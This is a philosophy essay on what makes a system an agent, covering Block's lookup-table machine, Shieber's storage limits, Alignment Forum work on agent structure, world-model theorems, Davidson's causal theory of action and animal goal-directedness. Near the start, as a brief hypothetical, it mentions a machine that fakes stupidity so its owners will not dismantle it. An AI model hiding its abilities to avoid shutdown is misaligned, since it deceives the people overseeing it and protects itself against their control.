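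The judge is still a weak point, because judges might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style and are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block removes the judge and assumes for the sake of argument that the behaviourist can satisfactorily define a "sensible" reply. Intelligence is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including those that nobody ever makes, which is the strongest version of the behavioural criterion applied to conversation.

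An intelligent being can lack that disposition. A paralysed person may understand every question and be unable to answer. A machine that believes its owners will dismantle it if it seems intelligent may pretend, perfectly, to be stupid. Block's remedy is to replace the disposition with a capacity. As a first approximation, he describes a disposition with a list of conditionals of this form:

If input i₁ occurs, the system gives output o₁.

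A capacity has an internal state in the condition as well:

If the system is in state s₁ and input i₁ occurs, it gives output o₁.

For the paralysed person, s₁ includes working muscles, and for the pretender it includes a belief that sensible answers will do no harm. Both have the capacity to reply sensibly, but neither is in the state needed to use it.

This version also lets a behavioural theory of agency cover people who can plan but not move. However, the theory must then specify which internal changes it allows. Block points out that if any change counts, Jimmy Carter had the capacity to bear children, because surgeons might have given him a womb. By the same reasoning, a lectern would have the capacity to hold a conversation, since someone might fit it with a brain. Block knows that a behavioural theory that mentions internal states already concedes a good deal to his side, but he allows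 it to do so in order to show that even a capacity is not enough.

An actor can fake pain without being in pain, so a disposition to wince and groan does not guarantee pain. But it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Similarly, anyone who pretends to have goals has at least the goal of deceiving people. Pretence therefore does not show that intelligence or agency requires more than the right behaviour, so Block needs an example of a system that behaves intelligently but has no mental states at all.

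### A machine that stores every conversation

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team that goes through them all and keeps those in which what one party says makes sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar device in 1956.

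The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance.

A smaller version stores a tree instead of complete conversations, with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. The tree is still enormous, even for a short conversation. Suppose the interrogator uses Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, and types three words at a time in any order. The machine then needs a reply to each of 850³, or about 614 million, possible opening remarks. The second exchange takes another 3.8 × 10^17 replies and the third about 2.3 × 10^26. A writer who composed one reply a second would need more than 500 million times the age of the universe to finish the third exchange.

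Block considers an hour-long conversation of about 100 sentences, each twenty words long. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of that length, which he admits is an arbitrary guess, there are 10^1500 possible strings. The tree branches only at the interrogator's fifty sentences, which reduces the number to about 10^750, still far more than the number of particles in the universe.

The added condition is about how the machine works now, not its history. Block says in a footnote that a machine with the same tapes would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident. His story of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, encourages the idea that the machine lacks intelligence because it borrows its answers. But Block thinks the problem is that the machine's processing is too simple, and admits that he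 cannot say how rich it would have to be.

This condition is modest enough to avoid the charge of chauvinism. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, but it does not require every intelligent being to produce such behaviour in the same way. Block imagines Martians who behave as we do but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be absurd to deny that they are intelligent.

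### From intelligence to agency

To support a conclusion about agency, Block's argument needs the further premise that an agent's behaviour must come from its own beliefs and goals, and that a thing without thought has neither. Someone who believes that bacteria are agents will probably reject this premise. The example also has to be extended, because agents do more than type. Block suggests a robot whose senses deliver information in small, separate units, like the black and white dots of a newspaper photograph. Such a robot can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each sequence. Block concludes that such a robot could have every behavioural capacity a person has.

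We can also apply the argument to agency without first asking about intelligence. Imagine a robot dog that stores a movement for every possible history of sights, sounds and smells over ten years. Like the real dog, it follows the bowl to the hall and looks for another way round a shut door. It even satisfies the condition that Kenton and colleagues set for agents, because the table has entries for histories in which the robot's movements have stopped having their usual effects.

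If the robot dog is not an agent, the behavioural criterion fails even when it covers everything a system would do over its lifetime. Wong's argument about withdrawing an ascription needed a case like this, in which what is inside changes while the dispositions stay the same. Most people would probably deny that the robot wants its dinner. But this verdict is less secure than the one about the toaster, because wanting one's dinner seems much closer to simply behaving in a certain way than having thoughts does.

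### Whether the fault is in the behaviour

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Ben-Yami therefore takes the example to support some version of behaviourism, and agrees with Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, there could be chaos inside.

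One way to develop this objection is to count the connections between a speaker's words, actions and surroundings as part of speaking a language. A person who says that it is raining will usually take an umbrella, and will stop saying it when the rain stops. Block's machine types sentences about the weather without responding to any weather, so a behaviourist who counts these connections can deny that it behaves as a speaker does.

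Another way is to wait until the tape runs out. After an hour the machine has no replies left, whereas Aunt Bertha could carry on. Block replies that people also stop eventually, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. His critic may answer that we should ignore death, boredom and failing memory, since these merely interfere with a person's ability to converse. The critic must then distinguish that ability from memory and motivation, but Block says that no behaviourist is entitled to distinguish between mental mechanisms. He also describes a machine whose programmers keep adding new conversations, without ever hearing what the interrogator says, so that the tape never runs out.

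Ben-Yami's reply preserves a behavioural criterion that demands more than good conversation. It is much less effective against Block's robot, which would pick up an umbrella when it rained. To defend the criterion, the behaviourist would have to find a fault in the robot's behaviour also, and Block designed the robot so that its behaviour has no such fault.

### Whether the table could exist

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle. He proposes also requiring that a system be able to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This excludes memorised answers. The requirement concerns what is inside the machine, but Shieber argues that a judge can check it from outside.

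First, Shieber shows how a sample of conversations can establish a general capacity. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, the probability that it handles at least 75 out of 100 chosen at random is below about 1 in 500, and for 750 out of 1,000 it is below about 1 in 10^27. A machine that does this well almost certainly has sensible replies for most of the conversations the judge never tried, and a memorising machine would need to have stored all those replies.

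He then calculates a generous upper limit on storage, 10^200 bits, by dividing the universe into the smallest regions that might each hold one bit. English carries about one bit of information per character, so 670 characters of conversation can go in about 2^670 different ways, which is more than 10^200. A conversation of about 140 words would therefore expose a memorising machine the size of the universe. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, 800 words would be enough.

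A store that large would also be too slow. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculates that the time signals take to travel reduces the longest test such a machine could pass from about 37 seconds to 27. A machine whose store was one mile in radius and held a terabit per cubic centimetre could not pass even a six-second test.

Block anticipates the objection that the tapes would be too big to fit inside a head. He suggests that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, which would let them fit. Shieber answers that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. But Block's main reply is that if the behavioural definition is supposed to tell us what intelligence is, one possible machine that meets the definition without being intelligent is enough to refute it,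 even if physics prevents anyone from building the machine.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different claims. Block refutes the claim that agency consists in having the right dispositions. Shieber defends the claim that in our universe, good enough behaviour is extremely strong evidence that a system is not just looking up its answers. Behaviour then serves as evidence that the system meets a further condition. Block makes the same point about Dennett's earlier proposal to count sensible replies as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. He says that anyone who accepts this proposal has already accepted psychologism.

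Shieber's calculation does not rule out machines that combine memory with other methods. Block suggests a hybrid with a few stored trees and some tricks like Weizenbaum's, which might do as well as the many people who would ramble or lose interest during a long test. Such a machine could be small enough to build. Shieber's result does not show whether it would think, and he says that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed.

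### Whether the table could think

Shieber and Block both assume that a giant table would be unintelligent. McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), argues that we can't take this for granted. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind, and we are willing to say it has mental states. A computer could then apply automatic rules to make the program faster, until all that remains is a table of its replies to everything anyone might type in an hour. Nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott argues that if we attribute mental states to the original program, we should attribute them to the optimised version too. He thinks we deny this because we look at the simple procedure that searches the table and forget the table itself.

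This would fully save the behavioural criterion, because the supposed counterexample would be an agent. But a transformation that preserves a program's answers need not preserve everything the program did. A printed table of square roots gives the same answers as a program that calculates them, but it doesn't calculate anything. McDermott's argument works better against the idea that looking things up is always mindless. Most adults remember that seven eights are fifty-six instead of working it out, and they are still thinking when they use the answer.

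### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

The table shows that good behaviour does not logically guarantee any particular organisation, though such behaviour might still guarantee one under realistic conditions. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems safe, have discussed this since 2019, when Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. They care about the answer because behaviour seen on some inputs may not carry over to others, as *Behavior versus structure*, a short page on the problem, points out. A system that is organised as an agent should go on acting like one in new situations.

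*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), by John Wentworth, describes the theorem these researchers would like to have. It would establish that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states, the system very probably contains a model of the world and a process that searches for actions.

Alex Altair tries to make this precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). In Altair's working definition, an agent has a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of its values that selects among those results. Altair then imagines running every possible system in a range of environments and discarding those that perform badly. The range has to be wide, because if all the environments were mazes without loops, a system that kept to the left-hand wall would always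 get out.

Lookup tables pass this filter, since for any system that performs well there could be a table with the same behaviour. Altair proposes to exclude them by also limiting the length of a system's description. Harwood, in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), supports this by noting that even an optimally compressed table keeps growing as it gains entries, while a program that computes the same answers need not. Altair also suggests adding environments until the table has no entry for what happens.

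Altair hopes to show that the longer the surviving systems run, and the closer they come to ideal performance, the more agent-like structure they must have. Neither that post nor Wentworth's contains a proof, and Altair would be just as interested in a disproof. A limit on description length constrains what is inside the system, much as Shieber's limit on storage does. So the theorem, if true, would show that behaviour together with a short enough description implies structure, not that behaviour alone does.

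It may be that only an agent could produce any good table we are ever likely to meet. But the agency would then lie in whatever produced the table, as with the thermostat and its designers. Block's example of a machine that arises by accident also shows that it is logically possible for a good table to exist without an agent having produced it.

### Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

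Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a narrower claim in *General agents contain world models*. They show that any system able to achieve a wide enough variety of long-range goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

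They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The system can see the whole state, every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The system chooses its actions deterministically, based on the goal it receives and what has happened so far. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. For every goal up to depth n, the system's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

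In the proof, the system faces a series of choices. Suppose a delivery robot can press a lift button that works 30% of the time. We ask it to press the button 100 times and let it choose between two goals, having the lift come at most r times or having it come more than r times. We set up the task so that its first move shows which goal it has chosen. If r is 10, it should choose more than 10, and if r is 60, it should choose at most 60. An ideal robot switches when r reaches 30, so we can infer that the button works about 30% of the time, without looking inside the robot or pressing the button.

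A robot that makes mistakes may switch a little early or late, so the estimate is less exact. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a button that works 30% of the time and a robot with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 if the robot can handle goals of up to 101 steps, and at most about 0.007 if it can handle goals of up to 10,001 steps. Even a system that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals. The model may still be a poor guide to very rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the probability of such an event.

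The result does not apply to systems that pursue only immediate outcomes. To have the best chance of an immediate result, a system must identify the action most likely to produce it, but it does not need to estimate how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot infer useful bounds on the probabilities from these choices, even when they are perfect. A system like an ordinary thermostat, which responds only to the present temperature, could therefore do its job perfectly without a model.

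They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained systems on varying amounts of experience, and every one failed completely at some goals, so the proof did not cover them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the systems learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to systems that cannot observe everything in their environment and shows that less general systems also contain enough information to recover a model.

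### Having a model and using it

The theorem holds whatever the system is made of, so it also holds for a lookup table. If Block's programmers stored a good action for every goal and every history, we could query the table about the lift and recover the same 30%. So we cannot use the theorem to distinguish a table from a system that plans.

A lookup table is like a book that lists the quickest route between every pair of railway stations. A patient reader could work out from the book how the lines run and roughly how far apart the stations are, but looking up a route doesn't use that information. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the system's choices encode a model, not that the system uses the model for planning or anything else.

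Their result still improves on the bare behavioural criterion. The interpretations that McGregor and colleagues found for every system can be trivial, but Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities, so a system that acts at random will not pass. This is a good reason to say that a competent system has information about its world, but it doesn't yet show whether the system has beliefs that guide what it does.

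To find that out, we could change something inside the system. If a robot uses a map, deleting one bridge from the map should change every route that crossed it and leave the others alone. In a table, no single entry stands for the bridge. As a comment on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes, each row of a table pairs one input with one output, and a program that computes its answers cannot be divided up this way. To make the table behave as if the bridge were gone, an engineer would have to rewrite every row in which the bridge mattered.

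Researchers already do experiments of this kind on neural networks. They look for internal activity that corresponds to, say, the position of the pieces in a board game, alter it, and see whether the network moves as if the position had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because expecting a sensible response to the alteration assumes that the network already has a model of causes. This is a fair objection to making such a response part of the definition of a model, but it is less damaging to the experiment, because the experiment can fail. The altered network might play as before or start making nonsensical moves, and either result would count against the idea that it was using that activity to represent the board.

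A system can also have a model that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Richens and colleagues point out that a system might know its environment well but plan badly, in which case their procedure may not recover what it knows. Similarly, a visitor who has memorised the street map but panics at every junction will take so many wrong turnings that nobody could reconstruct the map from their routes.

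## The nervous climber: must the system's own reasons cause the movement?

A person can have a good reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get one there. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but he may have gone only for the haircut.

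In a 1963 paper, the American philosopher Donald Davidson used this possibility to argue that the reason for which someone acts must also be a cause of the action. The paper is the first in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). If he is right, we cannot tell whether a movement is an action without knowing what produced it.

### Reasons as causes

Davidson explains an action by its "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude need not be a considered judgement. In his example, a man longs all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

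A primary reason shows what the agent saw in the action. Larry has two such reasons for going to Gus, and each shows something attractive about going, so we still need to explain the "because" in "he went because he wanted a haircut". Davidson argues that only causation can explain it. Philosophers who reject his answer need another way to distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he merely had. This problem became known as Davidson's Challenge.

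When Davidson wrote, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives a cause of the kneeling. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that wanting or intending to signal a turn fails this test because nobody can signal intentionally without it. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, not between events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the cause, say a spark, is still a separate event from the fire.

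Melden preferred to explain actions by their context. A driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is the way to do it, and he raises his arm. Davidson objected that this leaves out why he raised it, since he might have been waving to a friend at the same corner.

Davidson adds that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to be rid of him, and may sincerely name the wrong motive. So even an honest answer to "why did you do it?" does not establish which reason caused the poisoning.

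### Three spilled cups

In a 1971 paper, Davidson compares three ways a man may spill his coffee. He may tip out his cup intending to spill the coffee, he may tip it out thinking it contains tea, or someone else may jiggle his hand. He spills the coffee in all three cases, but the third spill is not his action. Davidson's rule is that an event is a person's action if there is some description under which the person did it intentionally. The man who expected tea spilled the coffee by intentionally emptying his cup, so that spill is his action.

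His hand and the jiggled hand might follow exactly the same path, so the movement alone does not show which man acted. The causal theory looks for the difference in what produced the movement. In outline, it holds that a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if:

1. the person wants something and believes that moving in this way will achieve it;
2. that desire and belief cause the movement; and
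3. they cause it in the right way.

Many later versions add an intention between the reasons and the movement. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that desires do not settle what we will do. Someone may want clean teeth and know they need to see a dentist, yet not set off until they intend to go.

So far this answers what Wong called the problem of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it becomes a theory of agents if we define an agent as anything organised so that its mental states would cause suitable movements in the right way. A system therefore needs states that function as desires, beliefs or intentions, and those states must be able to cause its movements. This condition concerns whether a particular reason produced a particular movement, whereas Block's concerned the kind of processing behind intelligent behaviour in general. The causal requirement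 is awkward for instrumentalists, because a pattern in someone's behaviour does not seem able to cause that behaviour.

### The climber and the wild pigs

In 1973, Davidson himself gave the best-known counterexample to the first two conditions. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hand loosens. They give him a reason to loosen his hold and they cause the movement, but he never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

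Philosophers call such a route from reasons to movement a deviant causal chain. The climber's case is an example of basic deviance, in which the chain goes wrong before the movement, so the person does not act. In consequential deviance, the person acts and the chain goes wrong afterwards. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. In a similar example by Roderick Chisholm, a nephew driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle.

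The climber matters more for a theory of agency. Whatever we say about the two deaths, the gunman and the nephew both acted, one by pulling a trigger and the other by driving a car. The climber did not act, but he meets the first two conditions, so the third has to exclude him. It cannot do this if "in the right way" just means "in the way that makes the movement an action", because that is what the theory was supposed to explain.

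Davidson considered David Armstrong's proposal that events must follow the steps of the agent's reasoning. The gunman reasoned that the trigger would fire the gun and the bullet would kill his enemy, and his reasoning did not include the pigs. Davidson was unsure whether the proposal could handle that case, and he thought the climber's case could not be solved. We might require the climber to form a further desire to loosen his hold, but that desire could unnerve him too. Davidson concluded that the theory gives only necessary conditions for action. Alvin Goldman thought that science should find the right way for reasons to cause an action. Most philosophers since have treated this as a philosophical problem and tried to solve it.

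### Keeping to the plan

Alfred Mele suggested that the intention must be the immediate cause of what the person does, which rules out cases where nervousness comes between the two. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between intention and movement in ordinary actions too, so we would still have to explain why they are allowed and nervousness is not.

Mele and Paul Moser also proposed that an intentional action must follow the agent's plan. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that a new accident can always be devised to fit the plan. Suppose the gunman planned to hit his enemy in the chest. He does, but a bullet-proof vest stops the bullet, and the enemy falls on a knife and dies. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill him, but Di Nucci argues that a plan detailed enough to exclude every such accident would be more detailed than any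 people really have.

This objection is not decisive, because even a rough plan to kill someone with a bullet excludes both the pigs and the knife. Di Nucci's other example is more damaging. Ian shoots at Jen, and the bullet follows exactly the path he intended, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of it halfway and guides it. The events match Ian's plan, yet Di Nucci thinks that the superhero, not Ian, killed Jen.

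The climber raises a further difficulty because people can open a hand without doing anything else first, so his plan might have had only one step. His hand opened just as that plan required.

### Sensitivity to the intention

Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and others ask instead how the movement would have differed if the circumstances or the intention had been different. A climber who lets go deliberately will open his hand wider if the rope sticks to his glove, and will try something else if he notices that a latch still fastens the rope to his harness. The nervous climber's hand loosens the same way in both cases.

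Markus Schlosser similarly suggests that the mental states must cause the movement in virtue of their content. An equally frightening thought with a different content, such as a plan to cut the rope, might have loosened the climber's grip in the same way. The content of his actual thought therefore affected his grip only through the fear it caused.

Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that when he kicks a ball, many of his leg movements are not responses to the content of his wish to kick it. But a player's movements can be sensitive to what she intends without her thinking about every muscle. If she had meant to kick the ball to the left, the small movements would have been different too.

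Sensitivity is a better requirement than a match with the plan, but it is too strict for very simple actions. A patient recovering from paralysis might be able to make only one movement, a twitch of one finger. If she makes it at her doctor's request, it is surely an action, although she could not have done it more slowly or with another finger. We could instead require only that the movement would not have happened without the mental states that caused it. But the climber's slip also meets this weaker requirement, since his hand would not have slipped if he had not wanted to be rid of his partner.

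The requirement is also too lenient. Peacocke himself imagined a neurophysiologist who reads my intention from the state of my brain and decides to produce exactly the motor impulses needed to carry it out. If I had intended something else, my body would have moved differently. But Buckareff reports in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that philosophers widely agree I do not act in such a case. As Bishop puts it, how my body moves is wholly up to the neurophysiologist.

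### A car coasting downhill

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt rejects the causal theory. He accepts that actions have causes but denies that a particular kind of causal history is part of what makes them actions. In his view, whether a movement is an action depends on whether it is under the person's guidance while it is happening. He gives the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and does nothing. Gravity alone moves the car, but its movement is still under the driver's guidance because the driver is ready and able to intervene if necessary.

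This handles the climber's case well, because he could not have stopped his hand from loosening if he had tried. It also covers things people do without planning them, such as shifting in a chair while reading.

Guidance has to mean more than self-correction, though. Carter recounts Frankfurt's example of a person's pupils, which widen as the light fades. This movement is purposive in Frankfurt's sense, because the body compensates for anything that would interfere with it, but the person does not guide it. Frankfurt therefore distinguishes mechanisms we can identify with the agent from those we cannot. He gives no clear test for telling them apart, so he assumes part of what his account was meant to explain.

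Being ready to intervene is not enough either. A driving instructor with a second set of pedals may be able to stop the car at any moment, but the learner is driving. Di Nucci, who defends guidance, might say that both are driving. He says similarly that Ian and a superhero who watches Ian's bullet, but never needs to touch it, may both have killed Jen. This is more plausible for blame than for action. An instructor who sat still for the whole lesson might share the blame for a crash, but she did not drive to the station. The obvious explanation is that the learner's intentions produced the turns and the instructor's did not, which makes causal history relevant again.

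Frankfurt has another argument against the causal theory. A spider's legs move when it walks, and they may move in the same pattern when a boy pulls strings tied to them. According to the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, Frankfurt argues that if spiders have no intentions, intentions cannot explain the difference between these two movements. He holds that the difference is the same in people, so intentions cannot explain it in people either.

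The argument's weak point is its claim that the difference is the same for spiders and people. Both may guide their legs, but people also do some things for reasons. The causal theory could then be right about intentional action without covering spiders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading it this way. The argument still succeeds against anyone who says that all agency requires intentions, unless they attribute intentions to spiders or deny that spiders act.

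### A body worked from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Peacocke describes a body that looks human and behaves as a human being would in all circumstances. A computer on Mars controls it by radio, using a vast list of what a typical person with a given past would do in response to any stimulus. This is a remote-controlled version of Block's machine, and the same doubts apply to it.

We can set those doubts aside by replacing the computer with an intelligent Martian operator who has plans of her own. The body now keeps its balance on ice and walks round obstacles, and its movements vary in fine detail with her intentions. Sensitivity and guidance are both present, but they belong to the operator. When the body walks to a shop, she makes it do so, and the body has no desire for anything there.

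Control from a distance does not by itself rule out agency. In Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), surgeons move his brain to a vat and connect it to his body by radio. If the body then waves to a friend, it is natural to say that Dennett is waving, since the radio has only replaced some nerves. So a controller can be part of a system without being inside its body, and we need to explain why Dennett's brain is part of the system but the neurophysiologist is not part of me.

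Bishop's answer in *Natural Agency* (1989) is that if feedback about how the movement is going returns to anyone, it must return to the agent whose intention started the movement. In Dennett's story it goes back to Dennett's brain, but in Peacocke's earlier example it may go to the neurophysiologist, who then makes the corrections.

Buckareff emphasises the second person's power to decide the outcome. Even if the neurophysiologist adopted a firm policy of doing whatever I intend, the policy would still be the neurophysiologist's. Buckareff argues similarly that if a surgeon implants a device that carries out my intentions only when they agree with the surgeon's, the surgeon is deciding the outcome through the device. By this standard, an artificial hand that obeys every signal from its owner's nerves is part of the owner, because no one else's intentions determine what it does. Philosophers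 disagree about milder kinds of help. Myles Brand thinks that I never act if the causal chain runs through another person's intentional action, while Bishop allows some exceptions.

Interference can also come before the decision. Derk Pereboom imagines a man called Plum who is about to consider whether to murder White. Neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which guarantees that he will decide to do it. Pereboom thinks Plum acts intentionally but not freely, whereas Buckareff thinks he does not act intentionally.

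Pereboom's verdict seems better. The neuroscientists have changed what Plum cares about, but his own reasoning still leads to the murder. If he found the door locked, he would look for a window himself. A controller's goals may count as the system's own if the system uses them to steer itself, even when someone else put them there.

### The unwilling addict

People sometimes feel that their own desires control them from outside. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants not to. He also has a second-order desire, a desire about his desires. He wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him, but the desire for the drug moves him instead, and he takes it. His belief and desire cause his movements in the normal way, and he guides those movements carefully, yet he feels helpless against the desire that moves him.

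Frankfurt thinks persons differ from other agents in caring about which desires move them. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires. If a person can be at odds with a desire for a drug, he can also be at odds with a desire about that desire, and adding a third level does not help.

David Velleman drew a more general conclusion in 1992. If people can disown the desires and beliefs that cause their movements, then the causal theory describes events in a mind without showing that the agent takes part in the action. Velleman looks for a motive that plays the agent's role and that nobody can disown while remaining an agent, so that he doesn't have to add a mysterious new cause. His candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who asks whether there is good reason to have this desire is already acting on it.

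Bratman agrees that the causal theory does not explain self-government, but he explains it through policies, while Velleman relies on a single desire. A former gambler may have a policy of giving the urge to bet no weight when deciding how to spend an evening. Bratman argues that such policies can represent where a person stands because they help to organize the person's life over time and determine which desires count as reasons. The person can also reconsider these policies.

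Mele replies that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. He also thinks that Velleman has misdescribed the addict, because a person who acts half-heartedly still takes part in the action, though in a defective way. The causal theory was meant as an account of acting intentionally, not of acting wholeheartedly or with self-control.

Comparing the addict with the climber supports Mele. The addict finds the needle, fills it, and hides it if someone knocks, while the climber's hand does nothing comparable. If agency required second-order desires or policies for living, infants and most animals would not be agents, and Frankfurt did not claim that. His account and Bratman's are better read as descriptions of a more developed kind of agency. To show that it has this kind of agency, a system would have to treat some of its own motives as unwelcome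 and act against them, as a drinker does by giving the car keys to a friend before a party.

### The agent as a cause

Other philosophers agree with Velleman that something is missing and think it is the agent. On Chisholm's view, the person causes the action, rather than any state or event in the person. Wallace, in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, rejects this theory but thinks philosophers underestimate its appeal. We ordinarily believe that we cause our actions, and it is hard to believe that our part in them is only the effects of our mental states. The theory also has a simple answer to the climber's case, since his nerves loosened his hand and he did not.

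Davidson's main objection is a dilemma about whether, when a woman raises her arm, her causing the movement is a further event. If it is a further event and also an action, we have to explain that action as well. If it is a further event but not an action, we have explained her action by something even more obscure. If it is not a further event, saying that she caused the movement adds nothing to saying that she raised her arm. C. D. Broad raised a related problem about timing. The woman has existed for decades, so her existence does not explain why her arm went up at noon and not an hour later. A defender can say that she used her power at noon, but that does not explain why she used it then. It is also unclear how anyone could discover whether a system had such a power, because two systems might have all the same internal states and differ only in whether they had it.

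Non-causal theories explain an action by its purpose rather than its causes. When we ask why Mary is eating asparagus, we want to know what she is trying to achieve, and a list of earlier events in her brain may not tell us. On this view, the climber did not act, because the movement of his hand had no purpose.

Such theories still have to meet Davidson's Challenge. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon do so by asking what Mary would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary ate asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it had it tasted dull, but not had it been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. They hold that her purposes make these statements true, and that this requires no causal relation between her mental states and her movements.

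The causal theorist can reply that this test sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose Larry was thinking only of his haircut, but would have remembered the cream soda and gone to Gus for that if he had not wanted a haircut. Then he would have gone even without wanting a haircut, although the haircut was his only reason for going. The test could allow for this by specifying that no other reason takes over. But a reason that takes over seems to be one that starts to produce the action, which is a causal idea.

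### One movement, two verdicts

A film of the climber's hand would not show whether he let go or lost his grip, so the behavioural criterion cannot separate the action from the accident if behaviour means only what a camera records. The stronger version does better, because the two cases differ in what would have happened if the rope had been sticky or if someone had shouted that help was coming. But the hand opened only once, and nobody can repeat that moment under different conditions. For single movements, behaviour is therefore only evidence about causes, and we would need other evidence, such as whether he was trembling and what he remembers thinking.

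However, the criterion was meant to identify agents, and the climber is clearly an agent because of everything else he does. The harder case would be a man whose every movement came about the way the climber's did. He never chooses to move. Whenever he wants something, the thought of it makes him so nervous that his limbs jerk, and the jerk happens to get him what he wants.

The climber would soon fail the behavioural test if his jerks did not adjust to circumstances. If they kept adjusting, year after year, to sticky ropes and safety latches, we would have little reason to go on calling them accidents. Nervousness would be the way his desires moved his body. So a system that passes the strongest version of the test, and has desires and beliefs that cause its movements, cannot be like the nervous climber all the time, unless someone else is making the adjustments. To rule that out, we would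 have to check whether the system has a radio receiver and, if it does, find out who is sending the signals.

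## The rat and the lever: must the system represent its goal?

When a hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray. After a few sessions, the rat presses steadily. The obvious explanation is that the rat wants the food and believes that pressing the lever will bring it. If so, the rat has the kind of reason that Davidson thought must cause every action.

Another explanation involves no beliefs or desires. According to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, a reward strengthens the connection between what an animal perceives and what it has just done. After enough pellets, the sight of the lever alone makes the rat press. Butterfill (2025), in *Lecture 09*, uses this law to define habitual processes. A rat with such a habit presses because of the food it received in the past, whether or not it expects more.

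A rat that wants the food and a rat with a habit could press equally often and earn the same number of pellets. In our terms, both are outcome-directed as long as the lever keeps working, but only the first is goal-directed.

### Two conditions

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to tell the two apart in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). They argued that we should explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show two things:

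1. the behaviour depends on knowledge that the action causes the outcome; and
2. the behaviour depends on the outcome's present value to the animal.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, add that the belief and the desire must interact rationally. A rat that knows pressing brings pellets but no longer wants them should press less.

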